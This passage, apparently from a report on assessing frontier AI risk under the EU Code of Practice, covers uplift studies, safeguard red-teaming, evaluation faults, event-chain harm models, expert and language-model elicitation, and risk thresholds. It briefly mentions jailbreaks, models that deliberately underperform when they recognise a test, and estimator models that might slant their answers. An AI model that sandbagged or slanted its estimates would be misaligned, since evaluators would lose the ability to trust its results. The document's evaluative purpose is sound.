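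Uplift studies need more data because researchers have to estimate a difference between two groups. Hong and colleagues found that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

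Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. The estimated ratio for a typical task was about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and were unlikely to have helped them enormously. The trial does not show that they made no difference.

Before relying on a null result, evaluators should check that the test can detect the ability or propensity it is meant to measure. For an ability, they can ask a human expert to complete the same task in the same environment. For a propensity such as deception, they can run the test on a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have the trait. If the test misses the trait in that model, a null result for another model is not evidence that the other model lacks it.

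### Testing safeguards under attack

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability may rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber tests before adding safeguards, to measure the model's full ability, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards reduce it. They also test close to release, in case training since the earlier tests has changed the model.

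The more a provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the Code requires the provider to test it. The tests must include attempts to defeat the safeguard, for instance by "jailbreaking" (using inputs designed to get past refusals) or by training the model further. The provider must also consider whether anyone has already got round its safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

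The formula for null results does not work here, because attackers learn from their failures and share what succeeds. A hundred failed attempts by one team are weak evidence that someone with a new idea would also fail. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, METR's template therefore requires that thousands of hours of red-teaming fail to produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that generally gets past the safeguards. This testing is expensive and covers only the methods known at the time.

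A safeguard test should include legitimate requests as well as attacks. A filter that blocked every question about biology would resist most attacks but make the model useless to medical researchers.

### Appendix 3 as a procedure

Appendix 3 of the Code sets quality requirements for the tests in a full assessment. The lighter tests that providers run between full rounds need not meet them. A provider could work through the requirements in the European Commission's text in this order:

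1. **Choose the team.** It must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. The Code's indicative qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a record of designing a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. In most cases, outside evaluators must test the model too.
2. **Give the team access.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its internal data and the version with the fewest safeguards. That may be a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The team also needs information such as earlier results and relevant training data.
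3. **Allow enough time and resources.** The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can find and fix faults.
4. **Elicit the model's full ability.** The team must use tools, prompts, computing power and further training to bring out what the model can do. It must at least match the skill of the misusers in the risk scenarios, and the tools and software with which people are likely to use the model.
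5. **Establish internal validity.** The results must be accurate for the test setting. The evidence can include adequate sample sizes, repeated runs, checks for confounding factors and close reading of what the model did.
6. **Establish external validity.** The results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The team can support this by using varied environments and documenting how they differ from real use.
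7. **Make the results reproducible.** Other researchers should get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can demonstrate this through independent replication, or by giving the AI Office secure access to the materials.

Twenty business days may be enough to run existing agent tasks, but not a large uplift study. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the laboratory sessions alone, and RAND's trial ran from September to January. A provider that wants such evidence before release therefore has to test an earlier version, then show that the final model is not materially more helpful.

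Studies are hard to reproduce when developers publish only brief summaries. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for a task, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Without such details, nobody can repeat the study or judge how far its result applies.

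Elicitation can change a result more than any other choice. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured the length of cyber task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle. The result rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) to 10.5 hours with ten million. UK AISI compared seven models on its two cyber ranges and found that performance rose log-linearly with computing power, meaning that each doubling added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau.

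Evaluators need a rule for when to stop a test. METR suggests running agents until their performance starts to level off, or until the cost matches what a skilled human would charge for the same task. If performance does not level off, the score depends on the cost limit. But a human's fee is too low a limit for some attackers, since a state that wants to disable a power grid might pay ten times as much for speed or secrecy. Evaluators should base the budget on the scenario and report results at several budgets so that readers can see whether the score was still rising.

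The team also needs information that only the developer can provide. METR's list includes whether anyone spent at least a week of full-time work improving the model's performance in complex agent tasks, and whether there are signs that the model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test.

### Common faults

Most faults leave traces that a reviewer can look for.

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
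|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Results change noticeably on repetition | Run more trials and report the uncertainty |
| Weak tools or prompts | The score still rises with a larger budget or better software | Keep improving the set-up within the limits of the scenario |
| Software bugs | Every model, or even a human expert, fails at the same step | Read the records of failed runs and repair the task |
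| Counting refusals as inability | Failed runs contain refusals; the helpful-only version scores much higher | Report refusals separately and retest with that version |
| Test questions in the training data | The model does much better on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | Use private or freshly written questions |
| Traces of earlier runs in the test environment | Later agents succeed unusually quickly | Reset the environment before every run |

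Sperisen and colleagues saw an agent use progress that a different model had made on the same target. They treat this as a warning that attackers could exploit systems that have been only partly repaired. It also gives testers a reason to check that each agent started from scratch.

Graders can fail as well. Emmerson and colleagues used two AI models to score answers to questions with no fixed solution, and one of them refused to score 12 of the responses in a sample. If the software had recorded those refusals as zeros, the tested models would have received the wrong scores. The two AI graders otherwise agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which suggests automatic grading is workable if someone checks a sample by hand.

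Weak tools, bugs and miscounted refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Leaked questions make it look more capable, which can also be a safety problem because it can hide progress. If an older model has memorised the answers to a test and scores 95%, a much more capable successor has little room to score higher. The Code allows lighter treatment of a new model as "similarly safe" only if it scores no higher than the earlier model on benchmarks. A leaked test, or one that has become too easy, could make a more dangerous model appear to meet that condition.

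## Estimating probability and harm

To estimate risk from test results, an assessor has to combine them with evidence about how many people would misuse the model, how often they would try, how strong their targets' defences are and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

Measures 3.3 and 3.4 of the Code cover this work. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this term. Providers can express the result as a probability distribution, a cell in a risk matrix or a score such as "moderate", so they have wide discretion over how precise to be.

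### The event-chain method

Murray and colleagues calculate the harm from a scenario by multiplying four factors:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Expected harm is the average over many possible years. The number of actors and the number of attempts are separate factors because AI may attract more people to a crime and may also let each of them work faster.

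Assessors estimate the probability of each step assuming that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If half of all attackers get into a network and 80% of those reach the valuable files, the probability of the second step is 0.8, although only 40% of all attackers reach the files. If an attacker can try two independent routes through the same step, assessors add their probabilities and subtract the probability that both succeed. With a 30% chance by email and a 20% chance through an unpatched server, the step succeeds 44% of the time (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06).

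Consider an invented scenario in which criminals break into a small company's network, spread through it unnoticed and encrypt its files for ransom.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Probability that all three steps succeed | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 | 1.75 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
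| Expected yearly harm | $60 million | $302.4 million | 5.04 |

Without AI, the criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 120 times. With AI, they make 2,400 attempts and succeed 504 times. The expected harm rises about fivefold, even though none of the four factors doubles, because the factors multiply (1.5 × 1.6 × 1.75 × 1.2 = 5.04).

Because the factors multiply, an assessor can compare their logarithms to work out each factor's share of the increase. The higher chance of success accounts for 35% of the increase, the extra attempts for 29%, the extra actors for 25% and the greater damage for 11%. Most of developers' tests concern the chance of success, so an assessor who looked only at those tests would miss about two thirds of the increase in this example.

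The same calculation can include safeguards. The figures above assume that every attacker can use the model's full abilities. If there is only a 25% chance that attackers get past the safeguards, the expected increase falls from $242.4 million to $60.6 million. The lower figure is only as reliable as the 25% estimate, which has to come from the safeguard tests.

### From test results to probabilities

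The full method has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with an actor, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and the attack itself into steps.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as a model's performance on the indicators improves.
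6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues use past attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and have a specialist review each model. To test this review, they sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, 3 of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. A test of one reviewer is weak evidence, but any assessor could repeat it with little effort.

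Baseline data are weakest on failed attacks, because attackers rarely publicise them and victims may not notice them. Without the number of failures, evaluators can't calculate the success rate or how far AI could raise it, even if they know how many attacks succeeded. For example, 120 successes in 1,000 attempts is a success rate of 12%, which AI could raise about eightfold at most, while 120 successes in 10,000 attempts is a rate of 1.2%, which could rise more than eightyfold.

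Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as indicators because uplift studies and red-teaming are expensive and soon go out of date. Benchmarks also let them ask about models that do not exist yet. They look for realistic tasks that they can rank by difficulty and that leading models have not already mastered.

The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to complete this step of the attack, given the hardest task that the model can reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. The researchers repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives them a curve they can use to estimate the probability for any model with a known score.

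Structured expert elicitation means asking experts for numbers through a fixed procedure. Murray and colleagues use one called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, compare their reasons and then answer again. For each question, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the range this way reduces overconfidence.

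In the last step, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. The assessor gets a spread of results instead of a single figure.

The ranges matter because a best guess is usually the most likely value, not the average. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If an expert thinks an attack will most likely cost $500,000 but could cost anything from $200,000 to $2 million, the average is $700,000, so an assessor who multiplied the best guesses would understate the harm.

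The spread describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much the harm will vary from year to year. A disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, but it costs nothing in most years and a hundred times the average when it happens. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

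### Why correlation matters

A simulation can give a false sense of security if it draws each factor independently. Suppose an assessor is equally unsure about all four factors, and the natural logarithm of each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each factor then has a 90% chance of lying between 0.44 and 2.28 times its median.

If the errors in the four factors are independent, a high value for one factor will often be partly offset by a low value for another. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the product is √(4 × 0.5²) = 1, and the 95th percentile is e^1.645, or about 5 times the median. If the errors are fully correlated, all four factors are high or low together. The standard deviation is then 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the 95th percentile is e^3.29, or about 27 times the median.

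| Correlation between each pair of factors | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Average, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 27 | 7.4 |

If the median harm in the ransomware example is $302.4 million, the 95th percentile is about $1.6 billion when errors are independent and $8.1 billion when they are fully correlated. Correlation also raises the expected harm, from about $500 million to $2.2 billion.

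Full correlation and independence are both extreme assumptions. Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. A weak test can also correlate the estimates, because if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, every estimate that depends on their results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty would outweigh all others if they included it in their models.

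They deal with part of the problem by drawing all the values in one run from the same expert, which keeps an alarmed expert's high estimates together. They do not link the number of actors to the chance of success, although easier crimes probably attract more criminals. Adding every such link is rarely practical, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and there are seldom data on any of them. A simpler safeguard is to run the simulation once with no correlation and once with strong correlation, and to publish both results. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the assessor knows to investigate the correlations next.

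### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur altering the payment details on a company's invoices to a leading state's cyber unit stealing weapons designs. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power networks.

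The researchers used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each scenario, the researchers compared attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with an AI that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud. An AI that could solve every task increased it significantly further. The results chapter shows the size of the increases only in charts. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. All four factors contributed to the increases, but the number of attempts per actor never contributed the most. Language models produced most of the estimates, and their explanations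 for this were limits on attackers' infrastructure and the growing risk of getting caught.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. One reason given in the estimates is that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the language models' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. For example, if the range for the attack that most likely costs $500,000 changes from $200,000–$2 million to $300,000–$800,000, the average drops from $700,000 to about $517,000, although the most likely cost is the same. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

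The invoice fraud result has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests the amateur's main skill, which is deceiving people by email. The language models that made the estimates for this scenario had to use an AI's hacking ability to infer how well it would write a convincing message. AI plausibly helps a lot with such messages, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence that it does.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

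The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should normally also give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were therefore probably much too confident. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. An assessor can catch both kinds of mistake with a simple check before running the simulation.

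The models leave out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can bypass all safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the weak treatment of extreme events lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results illustrative, and suitable for comparisons that help decide, for example, which defences to strengthen first. Even comparisons between scenarios need care, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on language models' estimates of AI's effect.

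### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than a handful of specialists can provide. Murray and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions as five cybersecurity experts, each with its own background and outlook. A human expert then checked the answers for plausibility.

On the small-company ransomware scenario, where a comparison is possible, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together, so two quantities that are each 70% lower give a product about 11 times lower. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in places more than ten times larger.

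The language model may still be right, because nobody knows the true values and the nine experts may have been too pessimistic. But if the experts are closer to the truth, the other eight scenarios probably understate the effect of AI. The language model's answers also varied less between the five personas than the experts' answers did, and it sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task. That should not happen, because under the terms of the question the AI can solve all the easier tasks too.

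Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity. The estimator is the same kind of technology as the model under assessment, so the two may share blind spots. A more capable model might also recognise how its answers will be used and slant them. Policymakers may distrust even accurate estimates produced this way.

So few specialists know both AI and a field such as biology that many assessors will use language models to estimate risks, despite the drawbacks. They can limit the effect of the models' errors by having people estimate a sample of the same factors, especially the quantities, and publishing how far the two sets of estimates differ. A provider should also avoid relying only on its own model to estimate that model's risks.

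### A survey on computer worms

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, covers only worms that encrypt, corrupt or delete data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

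The hardest part of making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", Halstead and Righetti's term for a way into widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both appeared within about two months of the exploits leaking. Before 2005, when defences were weaker, individual hackers often released large worms. If AI removed the difficulty of finding elite exploits, many people might be willing to release large worms again.

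The risk model has three factors: whether a class of attackers could launch such a worm, whether at least one of them would want to, and how much damage it would do. Halstead and Righetti multiply the first two to get a yearly probability for each of five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks. For two classes with probabilities of 10% and 20%, that chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Adding the two probabilities would give 30%, because it double-counts the years in which both classes attack.

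Thirteen "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and eight cybersecurity experts answered a survey in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered a second round of questions in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents had to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards.

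| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with this AI | 41% | 15% |
| Increase in that chance over the baseline | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with this AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The risk model gives a smaller increase in dollars, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counts only the first major worm.

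The baseline figures in the table are hard to believe. Two such worms have each caused at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, for an average of around $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' totals implausible and give more weight to their other methods. Extreme outcomes may explain part of the gap. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cause $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage in the year, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti, however, put the upper limit for one worm at roughly $150 billion.

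The two groups agree more closely on the relative increase, about three to five times, than on the dollar amounts. However, all the respondents had read a 16-page version of the study, and some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts, so their agreement that elite exploits are the main obstacle is not fully independent of the study. The respondents also had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody will be able to score their forecasts because the AI is hypothetical.

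These increases are measured against a different baseline from those in the nine cyber models, so the two sets are not comparable. Murray and colleagues compare AI-assisted attackers with attackers who get no significant help from AI. Halstead and Righetti compare a future AI with the AI that already existed. A provider can make its model look safer by choosing the second baseline, since each new model may add only a little risk beyond the one before. It should report the increase against both baselines, so that a series of small increases does not hide a large total.

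The survey also shows that estimates can quickly become outdated. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look too cautious. They do not consider the condition met, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

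### Other methods and when to use them

Jackson and other researchers had earlier proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. The event-chain method uses a simple network of this kind, but a fuller one can include common causes, defences and new evidence.

In an invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a high ability that the tests missed. An attacker completes each of three steps 80% of the time with this ability and 30% of the time without it. Because the ability affects every step, the chance of completing all three is 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.3³, or about 17%. Multiplying the average for each step, 45%, would wrongly give about 9%.

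The assessor then runs a new test, which models with the hidden ability pass 90% of the time and models without it pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises from 30% to 66%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to about 35%. The assessor can update the estimate this way without starting again.

These networks can require someone to supply many probabilities. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot represent loops, such as when defenders react to attackers, who then change their methods. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop doubted whether more complex models are worthwhile when the data are so poor. A small network covering the two or three most important common causes is often a sensible compromise.

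When even rough probabilities are hard to defend, an assessor can use bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", as Wisakanto and colleagues do. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, the assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A matrix then combines this likelihood with severity, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give one of ten risk levels.

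Expressing probabilities as ranges shows the uncertainty in each estimate, but multiplying the ranges increases it. Suppose that the capability certainly exists, that the chance of misuse is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and that the chance that misuse causes harm is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The combined chance is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the assessor would accept the lower figure but not the higher one, the evidence does not settle whether the risk is acceptable.

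A qualitative matrix rates probability and harm with words such as "unlikely" and "severe" instead of numbers. It is quick to use and suits risks whose harm has no sensible unit. However, one cell can contain very different risks. If "unlikely" covers 1% to 10% a year and "severe" covers $10 million to $1 billion, the expected annual harm in that cell runs from $100,000 to $100 million. A prediction that damage will rise tenfold can be shown to be wrong, but Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can disprove a prediction that uses a word like "significantly", so assessors do not learn from their mistakes.

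Numbers can also mislead, because readers tend to trust them too much. Halstead and Righetti accept this, but reply that qualitative judgements can be biased too, and that a number makes it easier to find out why two people disagree. They recommend using both kinds of estimate.

| Method | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event chain | Cyber offence and other misuse with clear steps and some data | Often ignores links between factors; weak on extreme events |
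| Bayesian network | Risks with important common causes or frequent new evidence | Needs many probabilities; cannot represent loops |
| Bands covering a factor of ten | New risks with little data; comparing many scenarios | Results can span several bands |
| Qualitative matrix | First sorting; harms with no agreed unit | Different readers understand the words differently |

For cyber offence, a provider should normally attempt an event chain. The Code permits a qualitative matrix, but a provider that used only this would struggle to call its method state of the art when researchers have published a more detailed one. For biological weapons, the steps are clear but data are scarce, so an event chain with probability bands instead of exact probabilities is more realistic. Loss of control has no non-AI baseline and almost no history, so bands or a qualitative matrix will often be the most that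 the evidence supports, perhaps with a small network to show which assumptions matter.

Providers can also use more than one method for the same risk. Jackson and colleagues found growing agreement among the workshop's participants that the field will need several models, as climate science does. Two methods may give very different figures for the yearly damage, yet both show that restricting access would reduce it more than a better filter would. A provider can then choose between those safeguards with some confidence, even without knowing how large the remaining risk is.

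## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

To decide whether to release a model, a provider needs an estimate of harm and a limit to compare it with. The Code leaves each provider to set its own limit.

### The Code's rule

In the European Commission's text, Commitment 4 requires signatories to write down and justify their acceptance criteria in their company framework. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include risk tiers. A provider must define its tiers by what a model can do, though it may add propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Without this condition, a provider whose model had passed every tier would have no defined point at which to pause and reconsider.

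The framework must also outline the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when the provider's models will reach the next tier. A provider that expects to reach a tier in nine months but needs a year to build the safeguards can then see in advance that they will not be ready in time.

A risk that reaches a tier may still be acceptable. For example, a provider may accept the risk from a model that can help a novice make a weapon if it has good evidence that its safeguards keep novices from getting that help. The provider must judge each risk separately and all of them together. If four independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3.9%, which may be too high even if each risk is acceptable on its own.

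Under Commitment 4, signatories may develop, use or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, signatories must mitigate and reassess them before proceeding, and may have to withdraw or recall a model already on the market. The commitment does not specify what probability or amount of harm is acceptable, so two signatories could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

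### The safety margin

Signatories must leave a margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may improve after the assessment, the assessment may have understated what the model can do, and someone may get round the safeguards.

Suppose a provider treats a tier as reached once a model can complete 60% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. (All figures here are invented.) The model scores 50%, with a sampling error of 6 points, so the true score could plausibly be 56%. The testers also had little time to improve the tools and prompts, and experience with earlier models suggests that better elicitation would add 8 points.

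adjusted score = 50 + 6 + 8 = 64%

Because 64% is above the threshold, the provider treats the tier as reached and applies the safeguards that go with it.

The 8 points correct an expected bias, which makes the provider's best estimate 58%, just under the threshold. The 6 points protect against an unlucky sample. Combining the two as if both were random errors (√(6² + 8²) = 10) would be a mistake, because the expected gain from elicitation will not cancel out by chance.

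The provider can shrink the margin by collecting better evidence. At a score near 50%, testing on about 270 independent tasks gives a sampling error of 6 points at 95% confidence. Roughly 1,070 tasks would halve the error, but the adjusted score would still be 61%. Suppose the testers then improve the tools, but the score rises only to 53% and they expect at most 1 more point from further improvements. The adjusted score is now 57%, and the provider can treat the tier as not reached. But if it plans to give the model new tools that could add 5 points within six months, it should apply the safeguards anyway.

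Nobody knows how large a margin should be in general. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company once required a fixed sixfold buffer in its testing. In October 2024 the company replaced this with informal estimates of future progress, because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure. The Code suggests using the accuracy of similar past assessments as evidence. For example, if a provider expected better elicitation to add 8 points on its last three models and later found that it added 15, the provider should not assume 8 points for its next model.

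The margin should also be wider when nobody outside the company has tested the model. A signatory that searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A provider that makes small changes to a model can compare the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time, instead of repeating the full assessment. The new model qualifies if it introduces no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, and has no other known difference that could materially raise the risk. The provider may ignore small gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

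The provider must still identify risks and run those benchmarks. But it does not have to arrange outside testing of the model before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report.

A reference model must normally have gone through the full process and had its risks judged acceptable. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 is exempt from this requirement if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

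The allowance for small gains could let risk build up over successive models. Suppose a reference model scores 50% and each of five successors scores 2 points more than the one before. Each gain is small, but the fifth successor scores 60%. The Code does not clearly prohibit a provider from using each model as the reference for the next, so a reviewer should ask for a comparison with the most recent model that went through the full process without exemptions.

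### One company's tiers for chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
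| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model adds | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | A substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
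| Anthropic's own plan | Filters, exemptions only for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for finding flaws, and security controls | Protection at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| Recommendation for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |

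Someone who reads only Anthropic's industry recommendation could easily mistake it for a promise. For known weapons, the company expects to meet the recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, where the recommendation calls for safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat. In its own plan, the company instead promises protection at least as strong as before over a wider range of uses.

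It is also unclear how measurable these thresholds are. "Significantly help" is not quantified, and Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This fits awkwardly with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. The company says it will use separate documents where regulations ask for more than the policy covers, so the policy alone is not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Code.

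In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) found a lack of common standards across documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anyone comparing companies should therefore compare them on each row of the table above and ignore the names of the tiers.

The baseline needs the same care. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with textbooks, 8% with a 2023 chatbot and 12% with a new model. If a tier means "at least doubles the success rate", the new model reaches it when compared with textbooks (2.4 times) but not when compared with the chatbot (1.5 times). Two companies that publish the same tier and test the same model could therefore promise different safeguards because they use different baselines.

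### Capability tiers and limits on risk

Other industries often set limits on the risk itself. For large airliners, regulators expect any one kind of catastrophic system failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, the limit allows about one such failure every 20 years. An aircraft can fail catastrophically in many ways, so the total risk is higher than the limit for each.

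No manufacturer can fly an aircraft long enough to prove that its failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, add backups and calculate how often the parts and their backups would fail together. They can do this because parts fail at fairly stable rates and nobody is trying to find the combination of failures that would bring the aircraft down.

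A developer of general-purpose AI has neither advantage. It also has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, because one conversation with a capable terrorist is not comparable to a million harmless ones. A claim that its model had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe would rest almost entirely on assumptions.

Even so, only a limit on risk addresses what the public cares about. A regulator can use it to compare a biological risk with a cyber risk, or an AI model with a chemical plant, and it accounts for how many people might misuse the model and how good the defences are. A capability tier does none of this, and would not distinguish between the two releases in the water-utilities example.

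A developer can test whether a model has reached a capability tier before releasing it. That makes the tier a good trigger for building safeguards, restricting access or commissioning a more expensive study. Falling below the tier does not show that a model is safe, unless someone has shown how the tier relates to harm.

A developer can make that link by working backwards from the risk it will accept. Suppose it decides that the chance of a successful biological attack with its model's help must stay below 1 in 1,000 a year, and experts expect 20 serious attempts a year. The chance of success per attempt must then stay below about 1 in 20,000. The developer estimates the test score at which a model would push the chance above that level and sets the tier there, perhaps at the 60% used earlier. If experts later expect 40 attempts a year, the permitted chance per attempt halves and the tier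 should move to a lower score.

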